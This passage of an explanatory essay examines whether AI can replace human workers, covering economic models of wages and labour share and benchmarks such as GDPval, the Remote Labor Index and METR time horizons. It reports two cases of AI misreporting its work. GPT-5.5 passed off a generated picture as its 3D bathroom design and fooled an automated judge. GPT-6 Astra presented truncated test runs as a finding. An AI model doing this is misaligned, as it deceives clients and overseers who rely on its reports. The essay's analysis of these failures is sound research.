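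Workers also need tools. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if AI gets more output from every unit of capital than people do, it will price people out of the market for capital. People would then earn only what they could produce without tools, however rich the economy became. Workers in Restrepo's model don't face this problem because they don't need equipment that AI could use better.

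Trammell's essay *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* helps explain why economists reach such different conclusions. In almost any economic model, full automation greatly increases output but greatly reduces the labour share. Total wages are output multiplied by the labour share, so they could rise or fall.

If people and machines still complement each other slightly, wages can keep rising as machines multiply. If they are perfect substitutes and natural resources are scarce, each additional machine makes workers less productive and wages fall. Wages can also fall if machines that work alone improve much faster than the tools people use. Trammell notes that only a small share of output currently pays for natural resources, so scarcity should not matter much at first.

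Restrepo also assumes that computing power will keep growing. According to Thompson and colleagues, the price of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Specialised AI chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have partly made up for the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation would have.

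For the labour share to fall to zero, investors must also keep buying chips. Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that rapid progress makes last year's hardware obsolete, so owners need high returns to cover the loss. If returns fell too low to cover it, computing would stop growing and the labour share would settle above zero.

Bara's extension of the model, in which workers can keep a lasting share of income, instead changes the assumption that machines can eventually do every essential task with a finite amount of computing. If a task needs a very large but finite amount, the labour share still falls, but later. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing as mental work, and computing grows by about 22% a year. The labour share drops from 100% to 50% after about 12 years, when AI takes over the mental work, and to zero after about 92.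 If computing doubled every year, AI would take over the physical work after about 27 years.

### Economies held back by their hardest tasks

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-ring seals in one of its booster rockets. The economist Michael Kremer later used the accident to illustrate how one weak part can ruin a complex product. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares the economy to a car with some parts that could handle 300 miles an hour and others that limit it to a much lower speed.

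Jones (2026) applies this idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Someone with a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as they would have had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) turn this into a model of growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The model depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is below one, even an infinite amount of one task cannot make up for the lack of another, so every task is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense.

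Suppose AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy and the elasticity is σ, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinite software would make the US only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all mental work, which they take to be a third of the economy, infinitely well. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth.

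That second result depends heavily on the elasticity. Output would rise by 50% if the elasticity were 0.5, and would more than triple if it were 0.75. The calculation also counts the replaced office workers as idle, though many of them could move into the remaining tasks and increase output further.

In their full model, AI also helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If automation continues to spread as it has across US business since 1950, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is much faster. In updated figures Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040.

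*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement about growth to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Jones's slower forecast is open to this objection because it bases the pace of automation on a period when no machine could do most mental work. It shows what happens if AI resembles earlier technology, but gives no reason to think that it will.

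In Jones and Tonetti's model, the long-run labour share depends on how many tasks machines eventually take over. If machines eventually do everything, the labour share falls to zero, as in Restrepo's model. If people permanently keep 3% of tasks, it rises towards 100%, because machines make everything else so cheap that almost all spending goes on the work that only people can do. If AI gets ever closer to doing every task without quite reaching the last one, the labour share stays at a little over 60%. In the slower version of the model, growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years.

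The island example can illustrate how the labour share rises. Suppose the machines cannot make wine, and everyone wants exactly four loaves with each bottle. The workers' 500 bottles then require 2,000 loaves, which 20 machines can bake. The other 980 machines are not needed, so competition between machine owners drives the price of bread to almost nothing, and the winemakers receive nearly all the income. In Bara's model, the labour share stays at 50% only because the model assumes people always spend half their income on physical work, however expensive it becomes.

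Catalini and colleagues apply the same logic to checking AI's work. They argue that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, human oversight, would limit growth. This is true only as long as humans must do the oversight.

### What this means for choosing a measure

The number of jobs, wages, labour's share of income and the need for people can move in different directions, depending on what AI can do and what else is scarce.

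| Case | Jobs | Wages | Labour share | If people stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do everything, and only labour and computing are scarce | Can last | Level off | Falls towards zero | Output barely changes |
| AI can do everything, but land or energy is scarce | Last only if people can live on the wages | Can fall below subsistence | Falls towards zero | Output barely changes |
| AI can never do some essential task | Move into that task | Can rise greatly | Stays positive and may approach 100% | Output collapses |

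The number of jobs is a poor measure of need, because people can keep working long after their contribution has become negligible. The share of tasks that machines have taken over is not much better. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate that share for US private business, and it gave about 33% for 1950 and 81% for 2023. Over the same period, the labour share of income fell only from 65% to 58%.

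Rising wages are not reliable evidence of lasting need either. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they earn more. AI can read scans, but radiologists also do other things, and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. If AI took over every part of a job, as self-driving cars may do with Uber driving, wages would fall. In Restrepo's model, this fall can be sudden when progress depends on better algorithms, because workers may earn a large premium until AI can do the last of their tasks.

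The labour share comes closest to measuring how much people are needed, but only once machines can readily replace them. On the island with 1,000 machines, workers receive 2.4% of income, and output would fall by 2.4% without them. In today's economy, workers receive a little over half of income, but output would fall by far more than half if they all stopped working. Determining whether people are still needed therefore requires estimating what would happen without them.

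## How does AI's work compare with a professional's today?

Four tests published since September 2025 give AI pieces of professional work done on a computer and assess the results. They leave very different impressions of how good AI is. On one, the best models match or beat experts most of the time, while on another no model has yet met the standard that an employer sets for its staff.

### Office documents, judged blind

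*GDPval* (2025) introduced OpenAI's test of office work, which covers nine large sectors of the US economy, including finance, healthcare, manufacturing and government. From each sector, OpenAI chose the highest-earning occupations that people do mainly on a computer. The test has 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Each task is to produce something a colleague or client could use, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. The tasks come from the work of professionals with 14 years' experience on average, and cover most of the activities that the US Department of Labor lists for their occupations.

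An expert in the field reads a task's instructions and compares two pieces of work, one by a professional and one by a model, without knowing which is which. The headline number is usually the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

A win-or-tie rate of 50% falls slightly short of equality with professionals. If a model's work were exactly as good as theirs and the experts called a fifth of the comparisons ties, the model would win 40% and lose 40%, so its win-or-tie rate would be 60%.

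When GDPval came out in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, human experts rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at least as good as the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish between models, and AI companies now tend to advertise other results. Neither OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, includes a GDPval score.

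OpenAI also published 220 of the tasks along with a free automated grader. The grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for expert graders. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with scores from human experts.

The win-or-tie rate counts a report that loses for its clumsy layout the same as one that loses for an invented figure, though the invented figure could harm an employer far more. A rate of 83% also doesn't mean that AI could do 83% of these jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests. They expect higher scores to indicate greater usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Accountants, by contrast, spend much of their day working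 out what needs to be done.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects instead of single documents. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, where they had worked an average of 2,341 hours. The researchers bought samples of the freelancers' past work for an average of $41 each, collected 550 projects, added some from elsewhere and kept 240.

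The projects span 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. The median price was $200, but some large projects raised the average to $633.

An AI agent, a model that can use software and take many steps by itself, receives the client's brief and the necessary files. Three evaluators then decide by majority whether its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the items on a list and still fall below professional standards.

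Evaluators agree with each other about 94% of the time. Unlike GDPval's experts, though, they know which work is the freelancer's, which could make them harder on the AI. The standard is also demanding because each sample is a finished job that the freelancer chose to sell. A second competent freelancer would probably not match it every time either.

The best automation rate has risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year:

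| Model | Automation rate | Equivalent number of the 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but the two organisations that run the index both list it as 15.8%. The scores for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic, whose table also shows 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

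Better models account for only part of the early rise. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that for the July results, they could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs. The researchers also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. They found that this helped, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

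### Why projects still fail

The first agents failed in obvious ways. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the reasons evaluators recorded, and some projects failed for more than one reason. The work was poor in 45.6% of failures, and evaluators described some of it as childlike. It was incomplete in 35.7%, for example because a video stopped early. Files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format in 17.6%, and the work was inconsistent in 14.8%, for example because a house changed shape between views. The few successes were mostly in editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and finding data.

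By July 2026 the failures were subtler. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with the emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise, which is a pointed oval. Fable 5's version looked far better than earlier attempts, but the small claws that hold the stone had a crude rounded shape that no jeweller would offer. Another client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice. The newer models' animations moved more smoothly and matched the voice better. A third client supplied an old scanned plan and photographs of a bathroom, and wanted an accurate floor plan and realistic pictures of the new design. The newer models drew more accurate plans, and Fable 5's was the best. A client would still have rejected Fable 5's work on all three projects.

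These projects require an agent to operate graphical software and to notice when the result looks wrong. The Center for AI Safety considers this kind of computer use the weakest skill of today's agents. The length of a project seems to matter much less, since models succeed about as often across the whole index on projects that took professionals a long time as on short ones. A time horizon, which assumes that longer tasks are harder, therefore fits the results poorly. In July no model could transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving video game, though a professional can do either fairly quickly. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours.

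AI models can improve quickly at tasks they were bad at. On a test of reading printed sheet music, which is easier than transcribing a recording, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.84. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing objects, 3D scenes and animations. If that is right, it may explain part of the model's sudden improvement on an index that includes many such projects.

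### The cost of checking

Having people grade 240 projects for every new model is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do the grading. The agent opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted it until its combined score for four older models matched the human evaluators' score of about 3%, then tried it on two newer models.

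| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how this can happen. Its 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface detail, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted that as the view of its design. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shape to catch this, and an agent that cannot use the software well enough to build the bathroom is unlikely to inspect it properly. This is an example of the danger Catalini and colleagues describe, in which AI shares the weaknesses of the AI it checks. It also suggests that the weakness is temporary, since an agent that learned to use the software could both build the bathroom and inspect it.

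The need for checking also affects how much money AI would save. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation, the fall in the cost of all the projects when a client chooses the cheapest acceptable option for each:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest costs) / (sum of the freelancers' prices)

If the AI's work is not acceptable, the formula uses the freelancer's price. Suppose freelancers charge $200 for one project and $600 for another, and AI completes the $200 project for $20 but fails the $600 one. The total cost falls from $800 to $620, a saving of 22.5%, even though the automation rate is 50%.

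The formula leaves out the money wasted on failed attempts and the time spent discovering that they failed. Fewer than one in six of Fable 5's results was acceptable, so if it had spent its whole $150 allowance on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each would have cost about $360. These figures are upper limits on the agent's spending, since it may use less than its allowance, but they leave out the wages of whoever checks the work.

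### Long workflows with a definite outcome

Agents' Last Exam (June 2026) tests agents on long professional workflows whose outcomes a grader can check. Its hardest tasks are in a separate tier. The score measures how well an agent reaches specified outcomes, not whether an expert would prefer its work to a colleague's.

In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, Claude Opus 5 55.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6% and Claude Fable 5 48.7%. OpenAI reported one overall score for each model, its best at any effort level. An overall score can rise because agents complete more of the easier workflows while they still fail most of the hardest tier.

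Fable 5's 48.7% here is about three times its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. Part of the reason may be that AI does better on work whose outcomes can be checked, as Catalini and colleagues' theory predicts. An agent doing accounting can check that the accounts balance before handing them over, whereas an agent designing a ring has to judge by eye whether the claws look right.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from the government's list of occupations. They prefer to test the fields where advanced AI will matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and their own test leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but it is less useful for finding out whether a society could do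 without human workers, because it needs its government offices however little they spend on AI.

### Eleven tasks from one employer

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do the work of its own staff. The project grew out of researcher Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly at work, trying AI on them and repeating the tests as AI improved. The models failed every task, though Ho expected them to succeed by the end of the decade.

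The larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports, had 11 tasks in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list five areas in *The Epoch Brief*: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Six models each received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help, so they had to identify which of the available material was relevant.

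*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) measures AI's work against the standard that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Graders use a rubric, a list of requirements that the finished work should meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

Hong and colleagues would have rejected every one of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. The 65% figure therefore does not mean that AI can do about two-thirds of the work. The requirements that models meet may also be the easy ones. For example, models were good at suggesting promising research topics but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

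A single mistake by an AI can do a lot of damage. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models but set the limit on how much they could write too low, so 22% of the runs ended before the model had given any answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Even if the rest of the report was well written and its arithmetic correct, anyone who relied on its main finding would have been misled.

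Somebody therefore has to find the mistakes before Epoch can use the work. This may take an expert nearly as long as doing the task, particularly when the errors are hidden in a document that looks finished. Other mistakes are easy to see but hard to fix by adding to the work. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow when it designed a graphic in Epoch's style, but it included so much information that the chart's point was lost, whereas Epoch's own designer produced a simple chart.

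*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above all others on Epoch's index of general AI ability.

Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the test difficult, but it also means that the average score understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. If Epoch removed every task as soon as AI could do it, the score might stay near 65% while the staff handed over most of their work.

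Eleven tasks are too few to represent the work of one research group, let alone an economy. The test's advantage is that the graders would have to use the results, so they know exactly what they need.

### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Source of the tasks | What counts as success | Who or what decides | Recent top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' work in 44 occupations | Work at least as good as a professional's | Experts who don't know which is which | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
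| Remote Labor Index | 240 finished freelance projects | Work that a client would accept and that matches the freelancer's | Evaluators who know which is the freelancer's | 41.3% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional workflows | A specified outcome | A check of the outcome | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Regular tasks at Epoch AI | Every requirement that an employee's work should meet | Epoch AI, using a rubric | 65% of requirements (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

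Differences between the models explain only some of this variation. A single model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, met 65% of Epoch's requirements and produced acceptable work on 20.8% of the freelance projects.

AI's results depend heavily on which tasks are tested. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within about a month of each other in 2025, when the best scores were 47.6% and 2.5% respectively. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to the content of the tasks and the context that comes with them. GDPval's tasks require documents, which language models produce easily. The Remote Labor Index includes more design, video and audio work, because earlier tests had concentrated on software, research and writing.

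The tests also measure different aspects of the same work. GDPval's experts choose the better of two documents, so a flawed document can win if the other is worse, but an employer has to decide whether to use the document at all. People also don't always prefer the work that meets more requirements. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the requirements and Opus 5.5 met 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher when graders compared the models' work directly.

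Scores can stay low for a long time and then jump if a client accepts a project only when it meets every requirement. If there are 20 requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability p, the agent's chance of producing acceptable work is p²⁰.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the whole project is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
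| 99% | 82% |

An agent that meets 65% of requirements would therefore almost never produce usable work. But raising the chance of meeting each requirement from about 92% to 96% would lift the share of acceptable projects from 17.9% to 41.3%, the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index. Real mistakes tend to cluster, and clients forgive some of them, so the share must rise less steeply in practice. The arithmetic still explains how two models released a few months apart can score similarly on a checklist but seem very different to a client.

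People who use the newest models describe the same unevenness. Mollick (2026) concludes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem. But the model is still well behind people at some part of many tasks, and one such part can be enough to keep a person in the job.

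All four tests also give AI work that somebody has already defined. The Remote Labor Index defines it most fully, because each freelancer supplied the brief and files after finishing the job, and the researchers asked them for anything missing. The AI's brief may therefore include details that the freelancer learned only by asking the client.

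## What does it take to say that AI matches people?

Each of these tests compares AI with a human baseline, meaning particular people working under particular conditions. A different baseline can reverse the result. The result also depends on how often the AI has to succeed, what its work costs and which parts of an occupation the test includes.

### One tax return, six baselines

Suppose an AI prepares a small company's tax return from a folder of receipts and makes two mistakes. These invented figures show how people might do on the same return:

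| Who prepares the return | Mistakes | Does the AI match them? |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult with a day and the official guide | 15 | Yes |
| A typical accountant with an hour | 8 | Yes |
| A typical accountant with a day | 3 | Yes |
| A typical accountant with a week | 1 | No |
| A leading specialist with a day | 1 | No |
| Two accountants who check each other's work | 0 | No |

The number of mistakes people make also depends on their tools and how they are paid. Without tax software, the typical accountant might make six mistakes in a day. Someone who has to pay for their own mistakes will check more carefully than someone on a flat fee.

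An AI that prepares tax returns better than the average adult may still be no threat to accountants, because employers don't hire average adults to do that work. An AI that beats the typical accountant could replace much of the profession but leave work for specialists. To show that people have no advantage left, an AI would have to match the best team an employer could realistically hire.

Published guidance differs on whom to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a large, representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, using the same instructions and tools as the AI. This is reasonable for comparing general mental abilities, but it is too low a standard for most occupations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people they tested for comparison,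 what qualifications and resources those people had, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's. It asks developers who tested nobody to explain why.

Giving people and AI the same tools is harder now that AI is one of those tools. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Better AI therefore raises the human performance that AI has to match, unless people aren't allowed to use it in the test.

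The AI's score also depends on the agent software it runs in. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on office tasks with several kinds of agent software. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% with one, 34.6% with another and 33.1% with a third.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures AI's ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which begins by timing people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can.

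METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For example, if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a fitted curve predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

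p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon is not the time the agent itself spends working, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

The 50% point is relatively easy to estimate because it lies in the middle of the curve, where a few faulty tasks make little difference. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. That many are needed because an agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all 300, so even a perfect score barely shows that an agent fails less often than that. The tasks must also be almost free of faults, because no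 agent could reach 99% if 2% of them were impossible.

The curve suggests how much shorter the horizon is at higher success rates. If b is 1, an agent with a 24-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a six-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The 99% figure is the least reliable because it depends on the shape of the curve far from the middle.

The horizon also depends on which people are timed. The people METR times have never seen the project, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so the same AI would have a shorter horizon if measured against their times.

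In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which the standard method ignores, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than any one model's horizon.

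Even the trend can be misleading, because a task that takes people longer is not always harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

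### Why long horizons are hard to measure

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model can also finish some tasks longer than its horizon. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that leading models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. If that continued, horizons would reach a month of full-time human work in the third quarter of 2027. On METR's original trend, they would reach that length in 2030.

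METR needed harder tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy to measure the leading models. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those took people eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, a few results can greatly change a leading model's estimated horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

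Choices in the analysis also matter more in this situation. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Longer tasks solve that problem but make the human baseline more expensive, because it requires paying skilled people to work for days on each task. According to Faisal, most human times for the new tasks are estimates, so on most of these tasks AI is not being compared with a measured human time.

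Work that depends on judgment is harder still to measure. In one new exercise, models had to design tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of progress. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier. But METR has few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

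Horizons seem much shorter on everyday work, based on data from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates based on METR's data were 33 and 41 times longer for the same models, but Naam inferred these from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability. Critics also point out that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. Correcting for these problems could shrink the gap, but the corrections would have to be very large to close it.

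### When 99% is not enough

An AI that succeeds half the time can be very useful if somebody can quickly discard its failures, but it would be no use for running a payroll. According to METR's note on limitations, some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

Even a 99% success rate per step can be too low for a long process, for the same reason that an agent can meet most of a client's requirements and still fail most projects. If each of 100 steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.9% makes the whole process succeed about 90% of the time, but a process with 1,000 such steps would still succeed only about 37% of the time.

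This calculation assumes that one mistake makes the whole process fail, but people catch mistakes and try again, and an AI can too. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten errors, and the AI then gets one more attempt at the step, also with a 99% chance of success. The chance that a step goes wrong falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the 100-step process now succeeds about 90% of the time. If the check catches only half of the errors, the process succeeds about 60% of the time.

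Retrying works only if the AI might succeed next time. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries and a perfect check of each result could therefore raise its success rate from about half to about two-thirds, but the remaining tasks would need a better model or a person. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as a payment to a fraudster who has already spent the money.

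A fair comparison would count people's failures as well as AI's. A payroll office is reliable partly because its staff check each other's work and its software flags unusual payments. AI with suitable checks should therefore be compared with the whole office rather than with one clerk who never makes a mistake.

### When the worse worker is the better buy

An AI can match a person's work and still cost too much, or do slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price. Suppose an insurance clerk costs $40 per claim and makes a mistake on 2% of claims. One AI is equally accurate but costs $60. Another costs 40 cents but makes a mistake on 5% of claims. The average cost of a claim is then

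price + (error rate × cost of a mistake)

The employer could also pay the clerk $10 to review each claim that the cheap AI processes. In this example, the clerk corrects four out of five mistakes.

| Who processes the claim | Average cost if a mistake costs $20 | Average cost if a mistake costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | $40.40 | $80.00 |
| The expensive AI | $60.40 | $100.00 |
| The cheap AI | $1.40 | $100.40 |
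| The cheap AI, with the clerk reviewing | $10.60 | $30.40 |

The expensive AI matches the clerk's quality, but no employer would choose it. The cheap AI does worse work but is by far the best choice when mistakes are minor. It remains cheaper than the clerk working alone until a mistake costs $1,320.

When a mistake costs $2,000, it is cheapest to have the clerk review the AI's work. The employer then needs only a quarter as much of the clerk's time on each claim, but still needs the clerk. That would change if the AI became accurate enough, or if another AI could do the review as well for less.

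### The work that nobody tests

Most AI tests cover a narrow range of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 tests of AI agents with 72,342 tasks in total. They used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to a US government database of 1,016 occupations and the activities they involve. The model's matches agreed with those of two human reviewers about 90% of the time.

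The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, mostly programming, although that field accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. A lot of other work is also done on computers. Digital tasks make up 88% of management work and 70% of legal work, for example, but only 1.4% of the test examples involved management and 0.3% involved law. The tests also largely left out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

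Together, the 43 tests covered 56.5% of the study's categories of work, and a single task was enough for a category to count as covered. The study does miss some of what the tests contain. For instance, it included only nine of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Even when a test includes an occupation, it may miss the hardest part of the job. Li and colleagues compare two tasks for a reporter. In GDPval, the task is to edit a story using sources already gathered. In JobBench, it is to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance and identify the communities at risk. The best agent scored 45.9% on JobBench, while leading models scored above 70% on GDPval. Stricter marking may explain part of the difference, since JobBench gives credit for a chain of reasoning only if every step is right.

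Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers favour tasks that are easy to describe and check. AI also learns checkable work more easily, so its scores probably overstate how well it does other work. But test designers often choose tasks that current models cannot yet do, which biases scores in the opposite direction. The lack of a test also does not show that people are better, since AI may already be good at some management work that nobody has tried to measure.

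Results also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. According to METR's later note, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. With differences this large, good results in programming cannot show that people have lost their advantage in work that nobody has measured.

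### Testing a whole occupation

To claim that people have no advantage left in accountancy is to claim that AI can match them at all of it. One regular duty that people still do better would prove the claim wrong. A test that could support it would need:

1. **Representative work.** The tasks should come from records of how accountants spend their time, including phone calls, disputes with clients and problems that arrive without clear instructions.
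2. **Strong human competition.** The AI should face the best accountants an employer could realistically hire, working in their usual teams with familiar clients, normal time and pay, and the latest AI tools.
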